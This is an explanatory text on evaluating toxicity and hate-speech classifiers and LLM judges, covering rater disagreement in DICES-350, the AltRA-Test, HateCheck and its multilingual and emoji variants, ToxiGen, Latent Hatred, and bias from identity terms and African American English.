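Most datasets have three to five ratings per text, which is too few to tell a lone dissenter from a large minority. For the DICES-350 part of *DICES Dataset*, Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023) had 123 people in the United States each rate the same 350 conversations, in which people had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe answer. The researchers removed 19 raters for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast, which left 104 ratings per conversation.

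The raters answered 16 questions about the chatbot's last reply, covering harmful content, unfair bias, misinformation, political views and policy violations. A single "yes" made the rating "unsafe". Just over 60% of ratings were "safe", 33% were "unsafe" and 6% were "unsure". DICES therefore measures much more than toxicity, and its low alpha partly reflects disagreements about politics and misinformation.

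Safety experts also labelled each conversation, and their label differed from the crowd's majority in 34% of cases. In 30% of conversations the experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe", while the reverse happened in 4%. A classifier that reproduced the expert labels perfectly would therefore be wrong about a third of the time when scored against the crowd's majority labels. Experts are not always stricter, though, as Zhang and colleagues cite an earlier study in which amateurs were more likely than experts to label posts as hate speech.

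The ratings also show that which racial group appears to agree most depends on the statistic. Aroyo and colleagues found that white raters agreed more than other groups when they measured the share who chose the most popular answer. But Omar and colleagues found that alpha was lowest among white raters, at 0.14, and highest among Latino raters, at 0.25. As in the four-comment example, this could happen if white raters chose one label much more often than the other. They would agree on many conversations, but that agreement would do little to raise alpha.

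With so many ratings, a developer can also see how unreliable small panels are. If 40% of people find a text toxic, a random panel of three will have a majority for "toxic" 35% of the time, and a panel of five 32% of the time. About a third of these panels would therefore label the text differently than a large crowd would, even if every rater was careful and honest. This means some apparent classifier errors are due to which people happened to rate the text.

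### What a majority vote hides

A majority vote can also hide systematic disagreement among raters. Suppose six people from group A and four from group B rate the same 100 comments. Everyone finds 80 comments harmless and 10 toxic. On the other 10, everyone in group A answers "harmless" and everyone in group B answers "toxic". The majority label for those 10 comments is "harmless", so a classifier that reproduces every majority label would also call them harmless.

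| Whose judgement counts | Toxic comments | Toxic comments flagged | Accuracy | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of all ten | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Group A | 10 | 10 | 100% | 100% |
| Group B | 20 | 10 | 90% | 50% |

The classifier has a perfect score by the usual standard, but it misses half of what group B finds toxic. This problem is hard to see from alpha, which at 0.78 is higher than for any of the three abuse and safety datasets above. Calculating alpha separately for each group would reveal it, since alpha is 1 within both A and B.

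The labels also depend on who was available to rate. If the developer had recruited four people from A and six from B, the 10 disputed comments would have been labeled toxic without anyone changing their mind.

In *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021) proposed comparing a classifier's predictions with the stable opinions of individual raters instead of with the majority vote. They first estimated how consistently each rater would repeat the same answer, so that occasional mistakes wouldn't count as opinions. Under this comparison, the AUC for one comment toxicity task fell from 0.95 to 0.73.

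Both figures describe the same classifier making the same predictions. The higher figure, 0.95, measures how well it predicts the majority label, and the lower one measures how well it matches the people whose ratings produced that label. A score of 0.95 therefore does not mean that users will agree with nearly every decision.

However, classifier errors don't fully explain the lower figure. A classifier that gives one verdict per comment can't match every rater when raters disagree. If 60% of raters find a comment harmless, the best possible verdict still contradicts the other 40%. A developer can calculate the highest accuracy any such classifier could reach against individual raters by averaging the share of raters in the majority on each comment. In the example with groups A and B, this limit is 96%. If the limit for a real dataset is 80% and the classifier reaches 76%, most of the mismatches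 come from disagreement between raters. If the classifier reaches only 60%, it could improve a lot.

Developers can also learn more from the classifier's mismatches with raters by sorting them by how evenly the raters were split. If the classifier flags a text that nine of ten raters find harmless, the flag is very likely a false alarm, but if the raters split five to five, the developer learns almost nothing about the classifier from the flag.

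### Can a language model stand in for a rater?

Human ratings are expensive, so developers increasingly use LLM judges instead. Comparing a judge with the majority label is unfair in one respect, because individual people also disagree with the majority. Omar and colleagues designed the AltRA-Test as a fairer comparison. It checks whether a model fits into a group of raters about as well as another person would.

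The test draws three human ratings for each text and calculates alpha. It then replaces one of the three with the model's rating and recalculates alpha. It repeats this 300 times with different random samples of texts and ratings. Alpha may fall by up to a tenth of the human disagreement, which Omar and colleagues define as 1 − α. The model passes if the drop stays within this margin in at least about 95% of the repetitions.

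The margin makes the test more lenient when people disagree more. On DICES-350, where human alpha is 0.20, a model can pass even if replacing a person with it lowers alpha by 0.08, while the margin is only 0.028 on ConvAbuse, where alpha is 0.72. In simulations, a model that answered at random could pass when human alpha was below 0.1, so the researchers recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2, a threshold DICES-350 just meets.

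Omar and colleagues tested eleven language models on DICES-350, and four passed when compared with the whole group of raters: OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna and GPT-5.6-Terra, and Google's Gemini-3.1-Pro and Gemma-3-12B. They repeated the test within each of 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13. Gemini-3.1-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra failed only with Latino raters, and GPT-5.6-Luna failed with them and with two other groups.

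The results don't establish that Gemma represents everyone and the other models don't. All the failures were narrow, and 13 tests give a good model many chances to fail. If a model had a 95% chance of passing each test and the results were independent, it would pass all 13 only about half the time. On the other hand, two of the researchers' choices made passing easier. They used each model's best prompt, and they included the ratings of all 123 people, even the 19 whom Aroyo and colleagues had removed for poor work. Careless ratings lower alpha, which widens the margin.

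Results for separate groups of raters are still useful, because a model can pass against all the raters together without reflecting a minority's ratings. In simulations with a larger and a smaller group of raters, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but one that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated, even if it made fewer errors than the human raters.

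Passing the test on one dataset is weak evidence that a model will pass on another. No model passed on Measuring-Hate-Speech, where raters agreed with each other much more than on DICES-350. Omar and colleagues found that about 100 texts with at least three human ratings each were often enough for the test, so developers can run it on their own texts. But the test can't detect mistakes that the model shares with the raters.

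### Ways to preserve the disagreement

The simplest alternative to a majority vote is to train on the fraction of raters who found each text toxic, known as a soft label, as Wulczyn and colleagues did. Soft labels are a good way to represent how contested a text is, but they don't record which raters found it toxic. If four of ten raters did, the classifier would learn the same score of 0.4 whether those four were all of group B or a random mix of both groups. The fraction also changes with the mix of raters, just as the majority does.

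A developer who records each rater's group can instead train a model to predict each group's judgement. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, also account for the group that the text is about, since a rater may judge an attack on their own group differently from an attack on another. Their model has one component for each rater group and one for each target group, and it adds the outputs of the two that apply. All the components share the part of the model that processes the text. With five rater groups and eight target groups, the model has 13 components, whereas a separate component for every pairing would require 40. Training those 40 would take a lot of data, and some pairings make up only about 1% of a dataset.

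Gupta and colleagues report better predictions of group judgements on two toxicity datasets. To get a single verdict, the user gives each group's prediction a weight. Suppose the model predicts that a member of group A has a 10% chance of finding a comment toxic and a member of group B has a 90% chance. Weighting the groups six to four gives 0.42, and weighting them one to three gives 0.70. At a threshold of 0.5, the comment counts as toxic only under the second weighting. The model makes the choice of weights explicit but can't determine which weights are right.

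Jury learning models individual raters instead, so two members of the same group can have different predicted opinions. In *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022), the user chooses a jury by allocating seats to people with particular characteristics, for example six women and six men. The system fills the seats with raters from the dataset, predicts how each would rate the new text, and averages the predictions. It repeats this with different raters in the seats and takes the median of the averages. The user can also see how the jury split. But the jurors don't read the new text, and the predictions of their votes are likely to be poor for people who rated few texts. The user can also allocate seats only by recorded characteristics. Gupta and colleagues object that collecting data about individual raters is more intrusive than collecting their group membership.

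The cheapest option is to prompt a language model to estimate a group's judgement, for example by asking what percentage of women would find a comment toxic. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 comments. For each comment, at least 50 members of the relevant group had said whether they personally found it toxic, and the share who did served as the correct answer. A single estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five direct ratings by group members.

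The result is weak evidence of accuracy, because a language model can match the average of a few ratings and still be far from the group's actual opinion. If 40% of women find a comment toxic, the average of three women's ratings will typically be off by 28 percentage points, and the average of five by 22.

The advantage also disappears as the developer collects more ratings. Amin and colleagues divide the expected squared error of an average of *k* estimates into three parts:

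error = *b*² + γ*V* + (1 − γ)*V*/*k*.

Here *b* is the bias, the average amount by which the estimates are too high or too low, *V* is the variance of individual estimates around that average, and γ is the correlation between their errors. Only the last part shrinks as *k* grows. Repeated estimates from one language model vary little, so a single estimate is about as good as the average of ten, and averaging does not remove their bias. Direct ratings from randomly chosen members of the group have no bias, so their average gets closer to the group's true opinion as more ratings are added.

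On DICES-350, the error of the one language model tested rose steadily as researchers combined characteristics to define narrower groups, and it was generally higher for less common racial groups. Most models were also worse than people at predicting how men's and non-binary people's judgements of the same comment differed. This is a serious weakness, since the main reason to ask for a group's view is to find out where it differs from others. Letting a model reason before answering sometimes increased the error, because the model shifted from estimating what people think to applying its own rules about toxicity.

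### Group averages and individual people

Predicting a group's judgement risks overlooking disagreement among its members. In the study by Sap and colleagues, Black raters found anti-Black posts more offensive on average than white raters did, but the two groups' ratings overlapped heavily. If ratings in both groups follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen Black rater would give a higher score than a randomly chosen white rater only about 58% of the time, so guessing a person's opinion from their race would be little better than chance.

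DICES-350 also suggests that age, education, gender and race don't explain most of the disagreement. If they did, people within each group would agree much more than the raters as a whole. But alpha within the 13 groups ranged from 0.14 to 0.25, compared with 0.20 for everyone together. The clean split between groups A and B shows what a majority vote can hide, but demographic groups in real data rarely divide so neatly.

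Grouping people by belief would predict their ratings better, but it would make it harder for developers to avoid choosing whose ratings count. They would have to decide, for instance, whether people with racist beliefs should help define what counts as racist. Gupta and colleagues argue that the targets of a comment may deserve more weight because they understand the harm better or have more at stake. Developers could also give every rater an equal vote, or weight groups by their share of the population. Agreement statistics can't determine which of these options is fair. Amin and colleagues accept that in high-stakes cases the people affected may need to take part directly, even if a language model could estimate their average opinion more accurately.

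The choice doesn't affect every text, however. In the example with groups A and B, 90 of the 100 comments get the same label whichever group's ratings are used. A developer can calculate the labels under several weightings and measure the classifier's errors on the texts whose labels don't change. The developer can then report the disputed texts separately, along with the rule used to decide their labels.

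## Testing for toxic text that the classifier misses

Misses are harder to find than false alarms because people rarely read the texts a classifier passes. In the earlier example of 10,000 random Wikipedia comments, the imaginary classifier passes 9,730, of which 18 are toxic. Someone reading the passed comments at random would read about 540 for each toxic one they found. Random sampling is still the most direct way to estimate how much toxic text a classifier misses, but it is a slow way to learn what kinds of toxic text it misses.

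Researchers write or collect toxic texts of a known kind and check whether the classifier flags them. Choosing these texts well requires knowing why classifiers miss some toxic texts.

### Why classifiers miss toxic text

Classifiers can miss toxic text with altered spelling or added symbols because of the tokenizer, which splits text into pieces from a fixed vocabulary. A common insult is often a single piece that appeared in many training comments raters called toxic. If someone misspells the insult or adds symbols, the tokenizer splits it into several pieces that also occur in harmless words. Readers still recognise the insult, but the classifier has learned little about that sequence of pieces.

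If people start using an ordinary word or emoji as an insult after the developer has collected the training data, the classifier will still score it by its older, harmless meaning. In their review of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues accept that changing slurs and coded language gave Jigsaw good reason to retrain the model. A classifier that someone downloads and never updates will fall further behind current usage each year.

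Classifiers also miss hostility expressed in ordinary words. Slurs and swear words predict toxicity labels in the training data so well that a model can get most labels right by learning vocabulary. It may then miss an insult that contains no offensive word, as Perspective did with the comment about dying "bitter and alone and forgotten".

Recognizing implicit toxicity also requires background knowledge. Even a human reader may find a text harmless if they don't know the stereotype, event or slogan behind it. Hartmann and colleagues audited five commercial moderation services and found that all five let through too much implicit hate speech, especially against LGBTQIA+ people.

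Whether a comment is hostile sometimes depends on the conversation around it, which most older classifiers don't take as input. For example, "That's where you belong" is a compliment under a photo of a winner's podium but an insult under a photo of a rubbish tip.

Finally, classifiers miss more toxic text in languages with little training data. *SEAHateCheck* (Ng, Kumaresan and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models on hate speech in eight languages and varieties used in Southeast Asia. Pangea, a multilingual model whose original training did not include Tagalog, had an F1 of 0.54 in Tagalog and 0.74 in Vietnamese.

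A developer can often identify the cause of a miss by editing the text and scoring it again.

| Suspected cause | Edit to make before scoring again |
|---|---|
| Altered spelling or symbols | Restore the standard spelling |
| Emoji or coded term | Replace it with its plain meaning |
| Hostility in ordinary words | Reword it as an open insult |
| Implicit toxicity | State the implied claim |
| Missing context | Add the earlier comments |
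| Little training data in the language | Translate it into a language the classifier handles well |

If the score rises sharply, the suspected cause is probably right, though the classifier can miss a text for several reasons at once. The translation check is the least reliable because Nogara and colleagues found that Perspective scored even harmless summaries higher in German.

### Functional tests and HateCheck

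A functional test checks one ability at a time, using short texts with a clear correct answer. *Evaluating ChatGPT's Performance for Multilingual and Emoji-based Hate Speech Detection* (2023) gives the example that a classifier should flag "I hate women" but not "I hate pizza". A classifier that has only learned to react to the word "hate" will flag both, so only the harmless sentence reveals the problem.

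HateCheck, published by Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues in 2021, is the best-known set of such tests. It contains 3,728 English cases in 29 functional tests, 18 of which use hateful text and 11 harmless text. Röttger, Seelawi and colleagues (2022) explain in *Multilingual HateCheck* that the tests were based on earlier research and 21 interviews with staff of non-governmental organisations who work on online hate. At least four of five annotators agreed with the intended label for 99.4% of the cases.

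| What the tests vary | Hateful cases | Harmless contrasts |
|---|---|---|
| Statements about a group | Insults, dehumanisation, implicit derogation and threats | Neutral and positive statements |
| Slurs | Hate that uses a slur | Reclaimed slurs, and words that only look like slurs |
| Swearing | Hate that uses profanity | Profanity without malice |
| Negation | A positive statement, negated | A hateful statement, negated |
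| Quotation | None | Replies that quote or mention hate to condemn it |
| Target | None | Abuse of objects, individuals or groups such as a profession |
| Reference | Hate that names the group first and attacks it in a later clause or sentence | None |
| Phrasing | Hate put as a question or an opinion | None |
| Spelling | Five kinds of altered spelling | None |

Most HateCheck cases come from templates with a gap for the name of a group. The gap is filled with each of seven groups (women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants), so a developer can see whether a classifier detects hate against some groups better than others. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues tested English classifiers, including two commercial ones, and found that they relied too much on keywords and performed better for some groups than others.

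HateCheck counts only abuse of protected groups or their members as hateful, so some of its labels are wrong for testing a toxicity classifier. For example, it labels "You are human garbage" as non-hateful because the insult targets an individual, but most people would call it toxic. Unless developers relabel or remove such cases, they will count some of the classifier's correct flags as false alarms.

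A good result on HateCheck also doesn't show that a classifier will catch most toxic text in practice. Suppose a classifier flags 95% of openly hostile texts and 40% of implicit ones. It will catch about 90% of all toxic texts if one in ten is implicit, but only about 68% if half are. Functional tests can measure the two detection rates, but the developer still needs a sample of real text to find out how common each kind is. Röttger and colleagues recommend using the tests alongside evaluation on real hate speech, because the tests can reveal specific weaknesses but can't establish general strengths.

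### HateCheck in other languages and with emoji

Multilingual HateCheck, which Google's Jigsaw commissioned, contains 36,582 test cases in ten languages. Native speakers with experience of hate speech research adapted the English cases instead of translating them literally. They left out reclaimed slurs and slur lookalikes, which have no direct equivalent in most of the languages, and added spelling tests for Arabic and Mandarin.

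Röttger and colleagues used the suite on a multilingual model that they had fine-tuned on hate speech in Spanish, Italian and Portuguese. On ordinary Spanish test data, its macro F1 (the average of its F1 scores for hateful and harmless texts) was 0.847, better than earlier published results. On the Spanish functional tests it was 0.695, and the model caught only 43% of the hateful statements that used slurs. The table gives its accuracy in six other languages, the last four of which were not in its hate speech training.

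| Test | Italian | Portuguese | German | Polish | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dehumanisation (hateful) | 95% | 91% | 94% | 88% | 93% | 83% |
| Implicit derogation (hateful) | 62% | 76% | 63% | 56% | 75% | 85% |
| Positive statements about a group (harmless) | 81% | 67% | 59% | 74% | 48% | 40% |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 34% | 19% | 29% | 35% | 18% | 10% |
| Condemnation that quotes hate (harmless) | 38% | 22% | 32% | 61% | 10% | 17% |

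The model flagged 85% of the implicit derogation in Hindi, its highest rate in any language tested, but it also flagged 60% of the positive statements and 90% of the negated hate. It probably caught so much implicit hate because it flagged most Hindi statements about a group, whether or not they were hateful. A developer who ran only the hateful tests would conclude that the model detected implicit hate better in Hindi than in Italian.

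The F1 for hateful cases can be misleading for the same reason. About 70% of the suite is hateful, so a classifier that flagged every case would score about 0.82. The fine-tuned model's scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.84.

Altered spelling affected accuracy more in Polish than in German. In German, accuracy on the five spelling tests ranged from 81% to 94%, almost the same as on openly derogatory statements with normal spelling. In Polish, it ranged from 58% to 73%, compared with 68% to 88% for normal spelling. The comparison is needed because a model that misses a respelt insult may also miss the standard version.

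Results in different languages are not directly comparable, since the cases differ. An average test has about 137 cases per language but only around 20 distinct sentences, because most templates repeat one sentence for seven groups. Small differences between two classifiers on one test therefore mean little.

HatemojiCheck applies the same method to hate expressed with emoji. Kirk and colleagues released it in 2021 after finding that existing classifiers handled such text poorly. They also had people write hard cases with emoji and trained new models on them. These models were better at detecting emoji-based hate and only slightly worse on ordinary text.

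### What LLM judges still miss

LLM judges do better than older classifiers on many of these tests. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric (2023), in *Watch Your Language*, ran several language models on 10,000 comments, half of them toxic, and found that they clearly outperformed the toxicity classifiers then in wide use. GPT-3.5, the best-balanced model, was still only 73% accurate. The models often missed implicit toxicity and sometimes lacked the world knowledge needed to judge a comment.

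More recent judges do far better on HateCheck itself. In September 2026, Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four models from Chinese providers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Their balanced accuracy, the average of accuracy on hateful and harmless cases, was between 95% and 97%. HateCheck has been public since 2021, so some of its cases may be in the models' training data, in which case these figures overstate how well the judges handle new text.

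Despite this high accuracy, two of the judges missed many more hateful statements about women than about other groups. Wang and Song compared miss rates on the 325 hateful templates that HateCheck fills with all seven groups. Hy4 missed 30 of them (9.2%) when they were about women, but an average of only 0.9% when they were about the other six groups, a gap of 8.3 percentage points. For DeepSeek the gap was 4.4 points. Classifiers built on BERT, an earlier kind of language model, had a similar weakness in 2021, when their error rate on abuse of women was about twice that for other groups.

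The judges also gave a reason for each verdict. In 22 of the 30 templates that Hy4 missed, its reason was that the statement about women expressed personal dislike or didn't target a group, but it cited protected status for at least one other group in the same template. A model's stated reason may not be what caused its verdict. Some of the sentences are also ambiguous. "I really can't stand women like you" could express anger at one person, but Hy4 flagged the same sentence about trans people, so ambiguity alone doesn't explain the difference.

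These misses also show why pairing a standard text with its respelt version is useful. When Hy4 missed one, it tended to miss the other (its errors on such pairs had a correlation of 0.55). Where it missed both, correcting the spelling would have done little, because Hy4 had misjudged the statement itself.

Putting HateCheck's definition of hate speech in the prompt barely narrowed the gap for women, although the definition lists sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's gap fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points and DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6, and both changes were small enough to be due to chance. The definition also made Hy4 miss 13 statements about immigrants that it had caught before, because the definition lists national and ethnic origin but not immigration status. HateCheck counts immigrants as a protected group, so its labels mark these answers as errors, even though they arguably follow the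 definition in the prompt. Anyone who writes a policy for an LLM judge should check that it names every group they want to protect.

Quotation still causes errors, but fewer than it used to. MiniMax wrongly flagged 27 of 173 replies that quoted hate in order to challenge it, so it would penalize about one such reply in six. Its accuracy of 84% is much higher than the 2022 multilingual classifier achieved in any language.

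Judges do worse outside English. The tests by Ng and colleagues cover Indonesian, Tagalog, Thai and Vietnamese, along with Malay, Mandarin, Singlish and Tamil from an earlier suite. Before fine-tuning, the twelve models' average F1 was lowest in Tagalog, at 0.67, and highest in Vietnamese, at 0.78. OpenAI's o3 scored highest in every language, between 0.80 and 0.89.

Ng and colleagues found that most models reliably caught threats, slurs and hateful profanity. The models did worst on replies that condemn hate, and also had trouble with negated hate, implicit derogation and attacks that refer back to a group named earlier. Altered spelling lowered accuracy in the languages where the team tested it. HateCheck found largely the same weaknesses in English classifiers in 2021. The models were also less reliable on hate against disabled people and people living with HIV than on hate about religion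 or ethnicity, probably because training data has fewer examples of the former.

The researchers also had a language model write more colloquial test cases, and o3's F1 in Indonesian fell from 0.89 to 0.82 on these. Native speakers checked a sample of the new cases and found that only 72% met all the quality criteria. Faulty cases may have caused some of the drop, so it is weak evidence that o3 struggles with colloquial text.

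In a separate stress test, *Harder to Defend* (Kang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that seven detectors of Chinese toxicity, including commercial services and recent language models, missed a substantial share of toxic texts.

Neither Wang and Song nor Ng and colleagues tested guard models such as Llama Guard, whose extra training may or may not fix these weaknesses. A developer who plans to use a guard model should run the tests on it, and repeat them whenever the provider changes the model. Kumar, AbuHashem and Durumeric asked two versions of GPT-3.5 to apply the rules of 95 Reddit communities, using the same prompts and comments for both. Median recall fell from 63% with the March 2023 version to 40% with the June version, while precision rose from 75% to 83%.

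### ToxiGen and Latent Hatred

HateCheck has only one test for implicit derogation, so researchers have built larger datasets of implicitly hateful text. For ToxiGen (2022), Hartvigsen and colleagues had a language model write hateful and harmless statements about minority groups, mostly without slurs or swear words. For some of the statements, they steered the model towards text that a classifier misjudged. The harmless statements mention the same groups as the hateful ones, so a classifier can't do well by flagging every mention of a group.

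Generating the texts automatically made a large dataset practical, but people checked only some of them. The remaining labels are correct only if the model wrote the kind of statement its prompt called for. The texts that Hartvigsen and colleagues selected to fool one classifier may be easier for a classifier with different weaknesses, so they are a poor basis for ranking the two.

ToxiGen may also be out of date as a test of what language models write, because its texts come from a model of the GPT-3 generation. *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested eight hate speech detectors on 7,838 texts that six language models had written about 34 identity groups. The detectors were generally effective but did worse on texts from newer versions of the models. A classifier that does well on ToxiGen could therefore do worse on the output of a current model.

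Latent Hatred (ElSherief and colleagues, 2021) contains tweets from extremist groups in the United States and their followers. It labels the implicitly hateful tweets by type, such as irony or stereotype, and gives a written statement of what each one means. A developer can run the classifier on both the tweet and the statement. If it flags only the statement, it detects the hostile claim when it is stated directly but misses it when the tweet implies it.

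This makes Latent Hatred closer than ToxiGen to what people post, but limits it to one country and period. It lacks newer slogans and coded terms, and a classifier could recognise its American references but miss those from other countries. Both datasets consist of isolated texts, so neither can be used to test whether a classifier recognises hostility that depends on an earlier comment.

Tests of implicit toxicity also depend on labels that can be wrong. If a rater doesn't recognise a reference and labels the text harmless, a classifier that misses the same reference is marked correct. If raters overlook a third of the implicitly toxic texts in a sample, a classifier that overlooks the same texts can have a measured recall of 100% and a true recall of 67%. Raters who belong to the targeted group, or who know the community the texts came from, can reduce this error.

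### Defences and their costs

Text normalisation converts altered text to a standard form before the classifier reads it. It takes little computation and no retraining, but the rules depend on the language and script, and someone has to keep them up to date. They can also cause new false alarms by changing harmless text, such as a name or technical term that resembles an altered insult. Scoring both the original and the normalised version lets a person catch some of these errors by reviewing the texts whose scores differ, but it doubles the number of texts to score.

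Models that read characters or bytes, such as the one Lees and colleagues built for Perspective, deal with the tokenizer problem more directly. But a text has several times as many bytes as tokens, so these models need more computation unless they group the bytes early on, as the Perspective model does. Neither byte-level reading nor normalisation helps detect an insult that is spelled normally, so a developer should first check what share of the misses involve altered text.

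Developers can catch other kinds of misses by collecting hard cases from people. In *Learning from the Worst* (2021), Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues asked trained annotators to write texts that would fool a hate speech classifier, retrained the classifier on those texts, and asked the annotators to fool the new version. They did this over four rounds. The later classifiers were harder to fool and did better on HateCheck, which is good evidence that the improvement went beyond the annotators' own cases.

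This approach is expensive and requires people to spend weeks writing and reading hateful text. Annotators can write only about references they know. The resulting data contain far more hate than ordinary text does, so a developer should recalibrate the classifier's scores on a natural sample.

Human reviewers can also check the cases where the classifier's confidence is low, but this works only if its confidence is low when it is wrong. Wang and Song found that the judges' stated confidence separated correct from incorrect verdicts well for GLM and DeepSeek. But MiniMax gave a confidence of at least 0.9 for 84% of its errors, so reviewers who saw only low-confidence cases would miss most of them.

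Retraining on new examples keeps a classifier up to date with slang and coded terms, but it can make other results worse. Ng and colleagues fine-tuned nine open models on hate speech datasets, mostly from social media. The F1 score of Google's Gemma rose from 0.74 to 0.86 in Singlish but fell from 0.77 to 0.65 in Mandarin. Scores on replies that condemn hate improved in several languages, though for many models they remained below chance. In Indonesian, some models got worse at implicit derogation. The researchers suggest that the training data contained many examples of open hate but few of implicit hate, which encouraged the models to rely on hostile words.

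Luz de Araujo and Roth (2022), in *Checking HateCheck*, trained a classifier on the functional tests themselves, which target known weaknesses. The improvement carried over mostly to closely related tests, and performance on ordinary hate speech data fell. The classifier had partly learned what HateCheck cases look like. A developer who trains on such cases should therefore exclude whole categories from training, such as every test of negation, and use those to judge the result. Holding back only a random selection of cases would make the score too high, because the classifier would have trained on close variants of them.

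## Testing for harmless text that the classifier flags

A developer can find false alarms just by reading the texts that the classifier flags. But counting the harmless ones doesn't show who wrote them. Classifiers are more likely to flag harmless text that names a minority group, uses a minority dialect, quotes abuse to condemn it or contains friendly swearing. A classifier can therefore have a low false alarm rate overall and still flag a large share of the harmless text that some people write.

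### Why a group's name raises the score

Abusive comments mention some groups so often that a classifier learns to treat those groups' names as signs of toxicity. Dixon, Li and colleagues (*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, 2017) traced this error in a classifier that Jigsaw trained on 127,820 Wikipedia comments. The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. If about one in ten training comments was toxic, as in the researchers' test sample, more than half of the comments containing "gay" were toxic. Early versions of the classifier gave "I am a gay man" a high toxicity score.

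Slides from a Jigsaw talk, published by Data Council, give more examples. "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" scored 0.82, and "A Muslim is someone who follows or practices Islam" scored 0.46.

Comments containing these names are more likely to be toxic. In the Civil Comments data, Borkan and colleagues found that 28% of comments mentioning gay or lesbian people were toxic, compared with 8% of all comments. The other 72% of comments mentioning them were harmless. A classifier that interprets sentences poorly keeps relying on the name as a clue, which someone who reads the whole sentence doesn't need.

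To measure the error, Dixon and colleagues filled sentence templates with about 50 identity terms, producing 77,000 test sentences, half of them toxic. Whichever term is used, "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" is harmless and "I hate all [term]" is toxic. Any difference in the false alarm rate between terms must therefore come from the terms themselves.

The researchers then rebalanced the training data by adding 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles that used the affected terms. For each term, they added enough harmless text to bring the share of toxic examples down to the average for the dataset. They did this separately for texts of different lengths, since toxic comments tend to be short. They assumed that the article passages were harmless, and a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were.

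Rebalancing reduced the variation in false alarm rates between terms by 29%, which left most of it in place. In a control model given the same number of randomly chosen passages, the variation rose by 5%, so the improvement came from the choice of passages rather than from having more data. The AUC on ordinary Wikipedia comments barely changed (0.960 before and 0.959 after).

### Three AUCs for each group

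A classifier's overall AUC, the chance that a random toxic comment outscores a random harmless one, can hide this kind of error. Borkan and colleagues instead calculate three AUCs for each group, using different pairs of comments:

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group.
- BPSN AUC (background positive, subgroup negative) compares toxic comments that don't mention the group with harmless comments that do. A low value warns of false alarms.
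- BNSP AUC (background negative, subgroup positive) compares harmless comments that don't mention the group with toxic comments that do. A low value warns of misses.

Suppose a classifier gives twelve comments these scores.

| Comments | Scores of harmless comments | Scores of toxic comments |
|---|---|---|
| Don't mention the group | 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 |
| Mention the group | 0.45, 0.65, 0.75 | 0.85, 0.90, 0.95 |

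Among comments that mention the group, every toxic one scores higher than every harmless one, so the subgroup AUC is 1. The BNSP AUC is also 1. The BPSN AUC is 0.67, because the toxic comment scores higher in six of the nine pairs that match a toxic comment from the first row with a harmless comment from the second. The overall AUC is 0.92, which looks good.

No single threshold works for both the comments that mention the group and those that don't. At 0.5, the classifier makes no errors on comments that don't mention the group, but it flags two of the three harmless comments that do. Raising the threshold to 0.78 removes these false alarms, but the classifier then misses two of the three toxic comments that don't mention the group.

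Borkan and colleagues used these metrics to compare the first version of Perspective's toxicity model with a later one that Jigsaw had trained on rebalanced data. On template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual" and from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay". The score of 0.43 means that the first version usually rated harmless sentences containing "homosexual" as more toxic than toxic sentences about other groups.

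However, harmless sentences with "gay" still scored too high. They outscored harmless sentences with other terms 98% of the time in the first version of the model and 97% in the later one. The later model ranked them below most toxic sentences, but a developer who filters with a low threshold, such as the 0.05 to 0.2 that Welbl and colleagues used on training data, could still remove many of them.

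The improvement was also smaller on real comments. It appeared mainly in comments under 100 characters, where Jigsaw had added the most data, and results changed much less across comments of all lengths. Results did not improve even for short comments that mentioned Black or Asian people, because Jigsaw had added no harmless examples for those groups. Rebalancing helps only with the terms and text lengths that the developer thinks to include.

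### Dialect

Classifiers also flag harmless text because of the dialect it is written in. Most research on this error concerns African American English (AAE), a dialect used by many Black Americans and some other people. In AAE, "I saw his ass yesterday" can simply mean "I saw him yesterday". *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) reports that Perspective scored the first sentence 0.95 for toxicity and the second 0.06.

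The researchers traced the error to the labels in two widely used datasets of about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets. They estimated each tweet's dialect with a language model that others had built from tweet locations and US census data. The probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated at 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller dataset and at 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

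They then trained a classifier on each dataset and compared its errors on AAE and on "white-aligned" English, the kind typical of mostly white areas. False alarms here are tweets that the classifier wrongly called offensive or abusive, and misses are tweets with a toxic label that it called harmless. (The misses for the larger dataset also include spam.)

| Training data | Dialect | False alarms | Misses |
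|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller dataset | AAE | 46.3% | 1.1% |
| Smaller dataset | White-aligned | 9.0% | 7.9% |
| Larger dataset | AAE | 26.0% | 4.2% |
| Larger dataset | White-aligned | 4.5% | 30.5% |

Both classifiers were too strict with AAE and too lenient with white-aligned English. But the classifier trained on the smaller dataset was 94.3% accurate on AAE and 87.5% on white-aligned English, so a developer who looked only at overall accuracy would conclude that it handled AAE better.

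The false alarm rate for AAE could be even higher than the table shows, because the table treats the raters' labels as correct. If raters wrongly labeled a harmless AAE tweet offensive and the classifier did too, the tweet doesn't count as a false alarm.

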